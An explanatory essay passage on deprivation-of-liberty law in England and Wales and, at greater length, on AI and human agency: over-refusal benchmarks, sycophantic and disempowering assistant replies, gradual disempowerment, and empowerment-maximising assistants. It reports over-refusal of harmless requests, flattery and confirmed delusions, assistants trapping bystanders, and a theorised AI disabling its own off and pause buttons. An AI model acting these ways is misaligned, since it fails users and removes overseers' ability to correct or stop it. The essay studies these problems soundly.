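| 2012–13 | 11,887 |
| 2013–14 | 13,715 |
| 2014–15 | 137,540 |
| 2023–24 | 332,455 |

The number of care home residents counted as confined rose tenfold in 2014 because the law began to recognise more residents' situations as a deprivation of liberty. Most of them were presumably living much as they had before. 39 Essex Chambers' *Three members of chambers appear in a landmark Supreme Court decision* (2026) puts the number of people deprived of their liberty in England and Wales at about 400,000.

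Local councils could not keep up. In 2023–24 they received an average of about 6,400 applications a week, and the backlog of more than 123,000 cases equalled about 19 weeks of new applications. The statutory time limit for a decision is 21 days. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, estimated that full compliance would cost about £2.2 billion a year, according to Solicitors Journal.

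The backlog also weakened the protection. According to Solicitors Journal, assessors and courts spent as much effort on people living contentedly at home as on people resisting coercive care. A woman trying every day to get out of a locked ward could therefore wait behind thousands of people who had no complaint.

However, the breadth of the test was only partly responsible. The checks were also elaborate, and the UK Supreme Court had said in 2014 that they could be simpler. The broad test might have cost much less to apply if an independent assessor had made a quick visit in each case, with a full investigation only where something seemed wrong.

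### The reversal of 2026

On 2 June 2026, in *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026), seven UK Supreme Court judges unanimously overruled the 2014 decision in Cheshire West. Northern Ireland's health minister wanted to issue a code of practice under which people without the legal capacity to choose their care could still consent to it by expressing their wishes and feelings. The code would have been unlawful under Cheshire West, so the judges had to consider whether that decision was right.

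They concluded that continuous supervision and a lack of freedom to leave are relevant but not sufficient. A court must look at the person's whole situation, including the type, duration and effects of the restrictions and how carers apply them. It may now consider all three of the facts that Lady Hale had excluded, and in difficult cases it can compare the situation with imprisonment in a cell. The court must also distinguish limits that carers impose from those caused by the person's own condition. For example, a man who cannot walk has not lost his liberty just because he stays in his chair.

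The judges also separated consent from legal capacity. People who lack the legal capacity to decide on their living arrangements can still give valid consent if they are aware enough of those arrangements to know and express whether they are happy with them. If there is serious doubt, the court should not infer consent. This approach gives far more weight to contentment, which is hard to rely on as evidence when the confinement may have shaped it.

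Solicitors Journal illustrates the change with an 84-year-old woman who has advanced dementia. She lives in a home with a keypad lock on the door, staff watch her around the clock, and she goes out only with them. She smiles when she comes back from family visits, calls the home "my place" and has never tried to leave. She was plainly deprived of her liberty under the 2014 test but may not be under the new one, although the restrictions on her are the same.

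Mencap, Mind and the National Autistic Society called the decision "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation", as The Justice Gap's *Supreme Court ruling ‘sets us back decades and removes safeguards’* reports. The charities fear that fewer people will have advocates and independent reviews, which would make unnecessarily restrictive care harder to detect. This objection is serious even if the judges read the European cases correctly, because carers now have to judge whether the arrangements are benign before anyone outside checks them, and carers who wrongly think they are benign will tend not to ask for a check.

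The new weight given to purpose would be particularly risky if a court applied it to a machine designed to keep people safe. Every restriction such a machine imposed would have a protective purpose, including the humanoids' removal of the doorknobs. The judges said that purpose is not decisive, so the humanoids could still fail the test because of how much they forbid and for how long. But their protective purpose would count in their favour, even though it is what leads them to confine people.

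An early case suggests how far the new approach may go. Solicitors Journal's *Re AR* describes a 25-year-old man with severe learning disabilities and autism who lives in a supported placement. Staff supervise him continuously, limit his access to the community and physically redirect him when they think it necessary. Judge Burrows found that AR did not understand the arrangements well enough to consent to them. But he decided they did not deprive AR of his liberty, because they were protective, helped him take part in daily life, and were fairly normal for someone with his level of need.

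That last comparison goes further than the 2014 dissent. Lord Carnwath and Lord Hodge had agreed with Lady Hale that the right comparison is, in principle, with a person of unimpaired health and capacity. If the comparison is instead with other people who have the same needs, a restriction becomes less likely to count as a deprivation of liberty as it becomes more common. If a care system supervised every autistic man in this way, AR's life would look entirely normal.

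AR's parents had asked for unsupervised contact, including overnight stays at their home. The judge refused for the time being but left open the possibility of more contact later. He welcomed the council's offer to pay for an independent advocate for twelve months, and declined to order a mandatory review because anyone with a dispute about the care plan could return to court. AR is unlikely to do that himself, so after the advocate's year ends, a new review of his restrictions may depend on his parents.

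## Language-model assistants that please users or refuse them

In an ordinary conversation, a chatbot can only answer or decline to answer, so it can influence what people do but cannot physically confine them. Developers train these assistants to avoid harmful answers and to give answers that people approve of. An assistant can avoid harmful answers by refusing legitimate requests, and it can win approval by telling users what they like to hear or by making decisions for them that they would do better to make themselves.

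### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal means declining a request that sounds dangerous but is harmless. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. When developers train a model more strongly to refuse harmful requests, the model may start to refuse this question too, because of the word "kill".

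The cause is similar to the one in the earlier calculation about hours spent outdoors. Training that penalised harm but gave no credit for the benefit of an answer would favour refusal whenever answering carried any risk, and answering a question about knives or medicines always carries some. In practice developers also reward helpfulness, so their models answer most harmless requests but still refuse some.

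Researchers measure over-refusal with prompts that sound dangerous but are not. XSTest (Röttger et al., 2024) is an early example, and OR-Bench (Cui et al., 2025) extended the idea to 80,000 prompts. Another language model usually classifies the replies. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), for instance, it labels each reply as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal, and the over-refusal rate is the share of replies with either refusal label. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) instead uses a five-step scale that runs from simply answering to lecturing the user or refusing even safe related requests. This is more informative because it distinguishes a model that withholds one detail but offers a useful alternative from one that ends the conversation, which leaves the user much worse off.

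In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026), the judging model's instructions state that the prompt is benign, so the judge does not decide which prompts are harmless. The measured rate is therefore only as accurate as the labels, and reasonable people would disagree about whether some prompts are harmless, such as a question about how to pick a lock.

Recent models do well on the older lists. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that current models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, consistently refused only 0.4 to 2.8 per cent of XSTest prompts. On FalseReject, a newer and harder set of harmless prompts, the rates were 15.2 to 45.2 per cent. Models still over-refuse, but the older tests are now too easy to reveal it. Neither range describes everyday use, because the makers of these lists choose prompts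 that are likely to provoke a refusal.

Some refusals come from a separate classifier, which a company can run to stop a request before the model replies. On a difficult part of OR-Bench, a classifier blocked 17.4 per cent of the prompts sent to Opus 5, and the model wrote a refusal to another 6.2 per cent. Almost three-quarters of the apparent over-refusal therefore came from the classifier, and training the model to be more willing would not change that part. If the company set a strict threshold knowing that it would block some legitimate requests, it accepted those refusals in advance, and it would be hard to call them a perverse instantiation.

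*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested small models that an organisation can run on its own computers. The models refused more requests about criminal law when the prompt stated that the user had legal authority. The paper cites a similar finding in cybersecurity, where explicit authorisation also made refusals more common. A prosecutor who explains her job may therefore get less help. Perhaps the models associate claims of authority with attempts to get around a safeguard.

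One remedy for over-refusal is to include the benefit of answering in the reward. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* does this for harmless prompts by averaging a helpfulness score with a score for not refusing. Somebody still has to label which prompts are harmless, so the difficulty of specifying the goal shifts to the labeling.

Over-refusal by the model itself is usually a perverse instantiation, since developers reject it and work to remove it. It is rarely constrained activity, because the programmer can find the command with a search engine in seconds. The prosecutor could be worse off if her office allows only one assistant.

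### Answers that users approve of

Developers commonly train assistants for approval by collecting people's choices between replies and building a preference model, which predicts the reply people would choose. They then use its predictions as a reward. Approval is a proxy for usefulness, and people usually give it before they know how following the advice turns out.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of harm in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. Their paper, *Who's in Charge?*, calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values. A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for each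 of these problems. For example, a conversation has severe potential to distort beliefs if Claude confirms a delusion or supplies fabricated information.

That was the most common severe problem, appearing in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software development, which made up roughly 40 per cent of use.

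The researchers also looked for evidence that the potential had become real. In 0.048 per cent of conversations they found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs, and in 0.018 per cent they found signs that users had acted against their own values. Some users sent romantic or family messages that Claude had drafted, then regretted it and said the words were not really theirs. Others came to believe in elaborate conspiracies after Claude agreed with them, and most of these users expressed no regret.

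These small percentages could be too low or too high. Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual harm are probably too low, because someone who regrets a message a week later is unlikely to go back and tell Claude. But other Claude models classified the conversations, and even a low error rate can distort the count of something so rare. Wrongly flagging one conversation in 2,000 would add 750 false cases, slightly more than the roughly 720 in which users seemed to have adopted distorted beliefs. The researchers report that more than 95 per cent of the classifications fell within one severity level of a human's. That check is lenient on a four-level scale, since "mild" is within one level of everything except "severe".

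In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a thumbs-up more often than average. Approval was well below average when users had acted against their values or made judgements that were not their own, probably because regret was often one of the signs used to identify these cases. But it stayed above average when users had adopted distorted beliefs. People who don't notice they have been misled have no reason to complain, so approval is least useful for detecting the distortions that users themselves miss.

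An innocent explanation for the ratings is that someone going through a painful break-up may be grateful for a patient reply, whether or not it also flatters them. Each rating applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more challenging answer.

It is also unclear how far training for approval produces these disempowering replies. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to invite them, generated 32 replies to each, and had a standard preference model choose the best. The chosen replies were about as disempowering as the replies overall. This suggests that the training did little to discourage such replies, but not that it strongly encouraged them. The preference model had learned to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may have offset some of the effect of training for approval.

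None of this directly measures constrained activity. Under the study's definition of disempowerment, a man who sends a scripted love letter can be disempowered even though he could have written his own, but someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars because she has GPS is not. The man still has as many options as before. If he relied on scripts for years, he might lose the ability to write without them, but a study of single conversations could not detect that.

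### Testing whether assistants leave decisions to people

Real conversations vary too much to compare assistants fairly. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) instead gave 25 models the same 3,000 artificial requests, 500 for each of six behaviours. It defines agency as a person's capacity to shape her future willfully by acting in her environment. OpenAI's o3 model graded each reply out of ten, deducting points for each fault. The table gives the average scores as percentages.

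| Behaviour | All models | Some of the differences |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for missing information | 24.2 | Four of the newest models scored 62.2 to 81.4, twelve older ones under 10 |
| Respects a user's unusual values | 42.1 | Meta 56.2, Anthropic 25.1 |
| Corrects a false statement | 39.6 | xAI scored highest, at 50.6 |
| Leaves important decisions to the user | 39.2 | Anthropic 59.5, xAI 17.8 |
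| Helps a student without giving the answer | 33.5 | Claude 4.1 Opus 62.0, GPT-5 42.9 |
| Declines to become a partner or adviser | 33.0 | Claude 3.5 Haiku 93.5, Claude 4 Sonnet 12.7 |

Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but were the worst at respecting unusual values. In the tests of unusual values, a user might care more about palindromes than about money, and a good reply would accept this without steering them towards money. Newer models were much better at asking questions, but the newer Claude models were far more willing than their predecessors to play the part of a partner or adviser. General progress in AI does not seem to improve these behaviours reliably. The newest models in the comparison date from 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about which current assistant is best.

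People also disagree about what supports agency. When 468 people graded a sample of the replies, o3's grades matched their average more closely than individual graders' grades matched the average of the others. The score for declining relationships is especially debatable, because an adult who wants an AI companion and understands what it is may find a refusal more restrictive than the relationship.

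The same problem links this test to over-refusal. Suppose an exhausted woman asks an assistant to decide whether she should leave her job, and says she will do whatever it recommends. HumanAgencyBench rewards the assistant for leaving the decision to her, but she might reasonably see this as another refusal of a legitimate request. A sensible reply would probably set out the considerations and perhaps offer an opinion, while making clear that the choice is hers. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers against trying to maximise the scores. An assistant that did so could become very tiresome by questioning people who only wanted a quick answer.

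### Scientists who crowd together

AI might also narrow what people do without refusing or flattering anybody. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined this possibility in the natural sciences in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*. *Nature* has since accepted a version of the study that covers 41.3 million papers published from 1980 to 2025. The researchers trained a language model to identify from titles and abstracts which papers used AI, and checked its labels against human experts' labels. It identified 310,957, or 0.75 per cent. Most of the period predates chatbots, and common methods included support vector machines and image-recognition networks, so the results for language models are preliminary.

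Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. But their papers together covered a narrower range of topics. To measure this, Hao and colleagues represented each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar topics lie close together, and measured how widely a batch of papers was spread. The median spread was 4.63 per cent smaller for AI papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22 per cent less likely to cite one another, which suggests that many people were doing work related to the same result without engaging with each other's.

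The likely reason is that AI works best where data is plentiful. The availability of data was related to where scientists adopted AI, while a topic's original popularity and funding were almost unrelated to it. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect, since scientists who already prefer topics with large datasets may be more likely to choose AI.

The comparison also does not show that science as a whole has become narrower. It is between batches of AI papers and batches of other papers, and AI papers are still a tiny minority. If they add to the work scientists would have done anyway, science may cover as much ground as before. Its range would shrink only if AI projects replaced work on neglected topics, for instance because a geologist with little data could no longer get a job.

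*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports a more favourable result. AI adoption is associated with greater novelty and more citations, though the benefits depend on how researchers use it. Both findings could be true. Ten teams might each do something new with the same protein database, so that every paper is original even though all ten teams are working in the same area.

This narrowing, which nobody imposed, is better described as an example of Goodhart's law than as perverse instantiation. Universities reward papers and citations as a proxy for the growth of knowledge, and AI makes it easier to produce both in fields that already have good data. A program that predicts protein structures has done what its makers wanted, and nobody gave it the goal of deciding what biologists should study. The narrowing is not constrained activity either, because a reduction of less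 than 5 per cent is not sharp and biologists remain free to study something else. Still, the case shows how a range of activities could shrink even if every AI did its job and every person chose freely.

### When an AI does what people intend

Today's assistants put only mild pressure on their users. When Sharma and colleagues let a preference model choose among 32 replies, all of them were replies Claude would already have written. A highly capable optimiser could search for replies that no current model produces, or plan over months to make a user easier to please. We therefore cannot infer how such a system would behave from the low rates of harm in real conversations. The thumbs-up ratings suggest a weakness that it might exploit, but they cannot show that it would.

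Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that a superhuman AI would reduce people's control over their lives even if it were truthful, sought no power for itself and did only what they intended. The claim does not extend to today's chatbots. An AI aligned to intent recommends whatever it expects a person to approve of, given her goals. But its recommendations also influence her goals, and simple, predictable goals are easier to satisfy, so the AI does better at its task if her goals become simpler. She may not notice the change, because people can feel in control when they are not.

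They illustrate this with a simulation in which a person repeatedly chooses among four actions that are equally rewarding in the long run. At first, random influences from the world change how much she values each one, and over 10,000 steps she keeps choosing all four. The researchers then add an AI that recommends the action it thinks she values most and slightly raises that action's value to her. Each nudge is only 1/200th the size of the random influence, but she ends up choosing a single action almost all the time.

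Such a small nudge can matter if it is repeated in the same direction, because random pushes mostly cancel out. After 10,000 random pushes of size 1, a value has typically moved by about 100, the square root of 10,000, while 10,000 nudges of 1/200 in the same direction add up to 50. In the simulation, the nudges tend to favour whichever action is already ahead.

The simulation shows that this can happen under its assumptions, one of which is that recommending an action makes a person value it more. But people also get bored. Someone who has heard the same song every day for a month usually wants to hear another, and in a model that included boredom, all four actions might stay in use.

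A reader of the online summary of *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* objected that wanting several good options is itself a human value, so an AI that learned human values properly would learn this one too and would not need a separate rule. Mitelut replied that agency needs priority over other goals because human values are flexible and biology sets no firm limit on how far they can shrink.

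Whether the objection answers the argument depends on when the AI consults the person, which also mattered in Hibbard's design. If the AI serves the intentions she has now, and she wants to keep her options, then taking them away violates her intentions and the AI was never properly aligned, so the objection holds. If the AI serves whatever she intends each day, the objection does not answer the argument, because the AI could shift her wishes a little at a time without ever acting against that day's intentions.

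Mitelut and colleagues would have the AI maximise a person's agency as well as her approval. They define agency as the total value of the goals open to her, where a goal's value depends on how much it would contribute to her well-being and how able she is to achieve it. Because a plain sum would let one greatly improved goal make up for the loss of all the others, they multiply the value of any goal that has become worse by a penalty factor, ζ.

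As written, the formula's penalty does not work when a goal disappears. Suppose a woman has four goals worth 5 each, and an AI raises one to 20 while making the other three impossible. If an impossible goal is worth nothing, the penalty multiplies zero, and her total is still 20. The penalty would have to apply to the value she has lost instead of the value that remains.

### Gradual disempowerment

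Mitelut and colleagues examine how an AI changes what people want. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose influence over society even if their wishes stayed the same. This could happen without any AI seizing power or suddenly becoming more capable.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well because they depend on people's work as well as their votes and purchases. A state funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its workers healthy and educated. That reason would weaken if most of its revenue came from the profits of AI companies. Companies that kept people in charge might lose business to faster competitors that did not, and the winners could use their wealth to influence laws and culture. Eventually people might be unable to command resources or change the course of events, which Kulveit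 and colleagues would regard as an existential catastrophe.

Two of them, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on the study of Claude conversations. That study suggests a possible earlier stage, in which teams of people and AI assistants outcompete people working alone, while the people in those teams hand over more and more of their judgement. The conversation data offer little support for this so far. Rates of potential harm were highest in conversations about private life and lowest in technical work, where competition between teams would presumably be strongest.

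Gradual disempowerment could constrain human activity on an enormous scale without any perverse instantiation. Each company's AI might earn profits exactly as its owners intended. The harm would come from the combined effect of many such systems, none of which was told to look after society as a whole. Correcting any single AI's goal would not be enough to prevent it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind for assuming that AI improves without interruption while people lose their influence. The criticism is strong where a scenario also predicts that institutions will break down, because advanced AI depends on chip factories, power grids and investors. It is weaker against Kulveit and colleagues, since an institution can stop serving ordinary people and still work efficiently. For example, an economy in which companies mostly sold to one another could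 still build better AI.

It is harder for them to explain why people would let it happen. Governments can tax and regulate AI companies, and voters and shareholders would keep their legal power for as long as these institutions lasted. Kulveit and colleagues answer that any country or company that held back would lose out to its competitors. That is plausible for a single company, but less certain for a large country or a group of countries acting together. Norway has earned a great deal from oil and remained a democracy, although it was one before it found the oil and still needs most of its people to work.

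## Assistants built to keep people's options open

If the danger is that people lose the ability to change what happens to them, one response is to make protecting that ability the AI's goal. Such an assistant would not need to know whether a woman wants to visit her friends or walk in the hills. It would try to keep both possible, along with anything else she might decide to do. This seems to address confinement directly, because the assistant's goal is to protect what confinement takes away.

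### Measuring control in bits

Most of this research uses empowerment, a measure of how much a person's actions influence the states that follow. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined it in 2005 as a channel capacity, which in communication theory is the most information a channel can carry. Here the person's actions are the message, and the state of the world some time later is what arrives at the other end. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, write the empowerment of a state *s* as

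*E*(*s*) = max *I*(*A*; *S*′ | *s*)

where *A* is a sequence of actions and *S*′ is the state it leads to. The mutual information *I* is the uncertainty about *S*′ before anyone knows the actions, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The maximum is over all the ways she might choose among her actions.

Suppose a woman stands in a hall with four doors, each leading to a different room. If she picks a door at random, an observer is uncertain between four equally likely outcomes, which is log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty. Learning which door she chose removes all of that uncertainty, so her empowerment is 2 bits. In a locked room with only one possible outcome, her empowerment is 0. It is also 0 if every door sends her to a random room, because her choice makes no difference. If she instead uses a lift with four buttons that takes her to the chosen floor 70 per cent of the time, and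 to each of the other three floors 10 per cent of the time, her empowerment is 0.64 bits.

Channel capacity is hard to compute, so many researchers use effective empowerment instead. This is the mutual information a person achieves by behaving as she does, rather than the maximum she could achieve. If the woman in the hall takes her favourite door 97 per cent of the time and each of the others 1 per cent, her effective empowerment is only 0.24 bits. If she always takes the same door, it is 0, the same as if she were locked in. Unlike channel capacity, effective empowerment depends on her habits as well as her options, so an AI that maximised it would have a reason to disturb a routine she was fond of.

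### Helping without guessing the goal

Du and colleagues illustrate the appeal of this approach with a robot that controls four doors. A person wants to go through door C, but the robot wrongly infers that they want B and opens only that one. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would open both B and C. Opening A or D as well would not increase that empowerment, because A is too small for the person and D leads to the same place as C.

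They tested this on a grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person and an assistant could move the blocks. The table gives the share of 100 trials in which the person reached their goal within 1,000 steps, followed by the average number of steps in the successful trials.

| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one correct | 100%, 4.35 | 100%, 2.57 |
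| Infers the goal from two candidates, neither correct | 92%, 4.51 | 55%, 3.30 |
| Infers the goal from every space on the grid | 90%, 4.35 | 50%, 2.27 |
| Maximises empowerment | 100%, 5.24 | 100%, 4.80 |

Inferring the goal worked best when the assistant had a short, correct list of possible goals. Otherwise it sometimes put a block on top of the goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further clue, and both stayed there until time ran out. The empowerment assistant never got stuck like this, but the person took longer to reach the goal because the assistant cleared space in general rather than one particular path.

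Du and colleagues also had 20 people play Lunar Lander, a video game where the player must land a spacecraft between two flags. An AI copilot shared the controls but could not see the flags. Computing empowerment during play would have been too slow, so as a proxy the copilot simulated ten random trajectories from the current state and measured how widely their final positions varied. Players landed successfully 33 per cent of the time with this copilot, and 17 per cent with one trained without the proxy. The copilot trained with the proxy had learned to steady the craft, which made it easier to steer.

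Variance is a rough substitute for counting options. Two possible positions at −10 and +10 have a variance of 100, while ten positions spread evenly between −1 and +1 have a variance of about 0.4. A machine that maximised variance would choose the two distant options over the ten close ones. This flaw did little harm in the game, where variance served mainly to keep the craft controllable.

Two later methods make the calculation easier. Franzmeyer and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant to maximise the number of choices open to another agent. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) write in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* that this measure depends only on the states the other agent can be in, not on its actions. That makes it simpler, but it may count states that the agent reaches without choosing to. Myers and colleagues (2024) kept the link to actions and estimated effective empowerment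 by contrastive learning, in which a neural network learns to distinguish states that followed an action from states that did not. The Du and Myers experiments both used simple grids and games.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to language models that suggest code. Their method cuts a finished program at a random point and trains the assistant to write what came next, but only for as long as the text is predictable. A language model estimates the probability of each successive piece of text, and the suggestion ends before the product of these probabilities falls below a threshold. With their simulation threshold of 0.80, if the next four pieces had probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.50, the assistant would suggest the first three. The programmer would write the fourth, because a real decision seems to begin there.

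When another language model played the programmer, assistants trained this way raised its success rate by an average of 192 per cent over a baseline trained without the stopping rule. Eighteen people then tried one of the assistants against an untrained model whose suggestions had a length limit, and 78 per cent said they would rather use the trained assistant. Participants accepted 8.1 per cent of the trained assistant's suggestions and 6.2 per cent of the untrained model's, and they deleted less of the text they had accepted from the trained assistant.

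The human study doesn't show that empowerment was the reason. The trained assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, averaging 44 characters, while the other made about 333, averaging 82. People may have liked being interrupted less. The simulations are some evidence against this, since just shortening an untrained model's suggestions did not produce the same success.

The connection to empowerment is also loose. Mutual information cannot exceed the uncertainty about a person's next action, so writing a completely predictable word gives her no control, and the assistant may as well write it for her. But a word can be hard to predict and still give her little control, such as a variable name that makes no difference to what the program does. The method would still leave that choice to her and might take over a predictable choice that mattered more.

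### Penalties for closing off options

Another family of methods gives the AI an ordinary task and penalises it for closing off possibilities. Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, penalises an AI for making states harder to reach than they would have been under a baseline, such as doing nothing. A cleaning robot that breaks a vase loses points because states in which the vase is whole can no longer be reached. Attainable utility preservation, which Turner and colleagues published in 2020, gives the AI a set of extra goals that it is not trying to achieve and penalises it for changing how well it could achieve them.

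These penalties restrain an AI that is pursuing another goal, whereas empowerment gives it a reason to give people options they didn't already have. If a woman is already locked in when the robot arrives, the penalty does not apply to leaving her there, because she would also have stayed locked in if the robot had done nothing.

The penalties also measure what is possible from the AI's point of view. Yang and colleagues point out that a place can stay reachable because other agents control the way to it, even if the person's own actions no longer matter. In Williamson's story, every room in Underhill's house is still reachable because a humanoid can open any of the sliding doors, so a measure of reachable states might register little change. But Underhill's empowerment falls sharply because he can no longer decide which room to enter.

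### When helping one person disempowers another

All of these assistants serve one person. Yang and colleagues asked what happens to a bystander who shares the space. They define bystander disempowerment as

*D* = *J*(reference assistant) − *J*(trained assistant)

where *J* is the bystander's effective empowerment, added up over a whole run with later steps counting slightly less. The trained assistant disempowers the bystander if *D* is above zero. The reference in their experiments is an assistant that acts at random.

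They also prove a theorem about when this happens. Some of the assistant's actions increase the user's empowerment and reduce the bystander's. Let *m* be how many more of these actions the trained assistant takes than the reference assistant over a run, *d* the least the bystander loses from each, and *g* the most the bystander could gain from everything else that differs. If *m* × *d* is greater than *g*, the bystander ends up disempowered. With *m* = 10, *d* = 0.2 and *g* = 1.5, for example, the bystander loses at least 0.5. The theorem is little more than a formal statement that a person whose losses exceed their gains is worse off. It does show that the assistant needs no wish to harm anyone, which was also true of the policy that held a car on the ramp.

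The experiments used Disempower-Grid, a set of small simulated worlds, each containing a user, a bystander, an assistant and some boxes. Yang and colleagues generated 400 layouts on a five-by-five grid, 100 for each row of the table. Each percentage is the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
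|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The range of 27 to 96 per cent therefore covers two kinds of assistant, and the worst result comes from the one that infers goals, not the one that maximises empowerment. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because it treated their movements as interference. The empowerment assistant had less reason to do so, because its calculations already assumed that the bystander would move at random.

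Even so, the assistant that maximised the user's empowerment blocked bystanders. In one layout, it pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, could not pull the boxes back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the run. In another, the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the assistant left them there because the user never needed to go to that corner.

By the definition, any drop counts, however small, so an assistant that helped bystanders as often as it hurt them would score around 50 per cent. Most of the figures are near that, and the 27 and 31 per cent suggest that bystanders usually lost nothing. Only the 96 per cent clearly shows a pattern of harm. The figures also depend on the reference, which is an assistant that moves boxes at random. That assistant will sometimes free a trapped bystander by accident, so one that leaves them trapped counts as disempowering them, even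 though the bystander in the corner lost nothing compared with having no assistant at all.

An obvious fix is to have the assistant maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52 per cent of them and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals.

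### Counting everybody's power

A plain sum also treats 5 bits for one person and 1 for another as equal to 3 bits each. Heitzig and Potham address this in two papers that design an objective for an AI that affects many people. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (August 2025) introduced the approach. A year later, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) derived a revised version from explicit axioms.

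In both versions, the AI considers a wide range of goals a person might have and estimates how well she could achieve each one if she had it. It never tries to learn what any particular person wants. The reasons given are that people's goals change, that the same behaviour can fit different goals, and that predictions of goals will always be uncertain. Because the AI's score does not depend on which goal she actually has, the AI cannot raise it by making her easier to please, as it could in designs that aim at happiness or approval.

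In the 2026 version, *C* is the probability that she achieves a given goal, reduced for delay. Her individual power is

*I* = log₂ Σ *C*^ζ

where the sum is over all her possible goals. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which rewards reliability, and Heitzig and Potham favour a value of 2. If she can choose between two certain outcomes, *I* is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If she can only choose between two coin tosses, each with two outcomes of its own, there are four goals that she can achieve with probability ½. Then *I* is log₂ (4 × ¼) = 0 bits, although her empowerment by the older definition would still be 1 bit.

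The AI then combines everyone's individual power into one number:

*P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ*I*)

This sum is over people, and a larger ξ gives more protection to those with the least power. With two people and ξ = 1, *P* is 2 if each has 3 bits, but 0.91 if one has 5 bits and the other has 1. If one person has only 1 bit, *P* cannot exceed 1, however much power the other has.

Heitzig and Potham prove that no gains to *k* other people who start with one bit each can justify taking one person's last bit, as long as *k* is no more than 2^ξ − 1. When ξ is 1, this protects her against gains to one other person. To protect her against gains to eight billion, ξ would have to be about 33. At that setting the AI would give almost no weight to anyone except the person with the least power, so its makers would have to decide how much of everyone else's freedom to give up for hers.

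The AI also weighs power over time and under uncertainty. It maximises softly, which means it chooses better actions more often but does not always take the best one, because the formula probably misses something important about power. The quantilizer is a similar precaution.

The 2026 paper derives some of the resulting behaviour in toy models and only hypothesises the rest.

| Behaviour | Basis |
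|---|---|
| Offers a limited number of options | Derived |
| Asks for confirmation before obeying | Derived, for an AI that ignores later power |
| Makes binding commitments about what it will do | Derived, for a perfectly rational person |
| Usually allows people to pause it but not to destroy it | Derived |
| Withholds dangerous things from people likely to hurt themselves | Hypothesised |
| Follows social norms | Hypothesised |
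| Usually divides resources equally | Hypothesised |
| May gain more power than the people it helps | Hypothesised |
| May give people false beliefs about one another | Hypothesised |

Every derived result concerns a single person, so none of them covers how the AI would divide power among people. The paper also reports no experiments.

The result about confirmation is the most reassuring. Suppose a person gives the wrong order 10 per cent of the time, and each step of delay reduces her ability to get what she wants by 1 per cent. That ability is 0.89 if the AI obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks her to confirm once, and 0.958 if it asks twice. The AI therefore asks once and then obeys.

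The result about the two buttons is more worrying. In most versions of the model, the AI disables the button that would destroy it, because pressing it would permanently deprive people of the AI's help. It leaves the pause button working unless people are too likely to use the buttons or depend too much on the AI. The AI has more reason to disable the pause button too as it becomes more useful. Sledge's humanoids also resisted any change to their purpose, and an AI whose measure of power was wrong would be just as hard to correct.

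### How an options goal goes wrong

An assistant can perversely instantiate the goal of preserving people's options, most simply by preventing people from using them. Suppose a woman wants to give up her job and flat to join an enclosed religious order. She now has eight ways of life open to her, including this one, and would have two after joining. Her options would fall from 3 bits to 1, so an assistant that maximised them would have a reason to discard her application.

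Similarly, in the Lunar Lander experiments, the copilot overrode the player and hovered when the empowerment proxy had too much weight in its reward. A craft in the air can still go in many directions, but one that has landed cannot, so the copilot kept the player from landing. Du and colleagues gave the proxy a weight of only 0.001.

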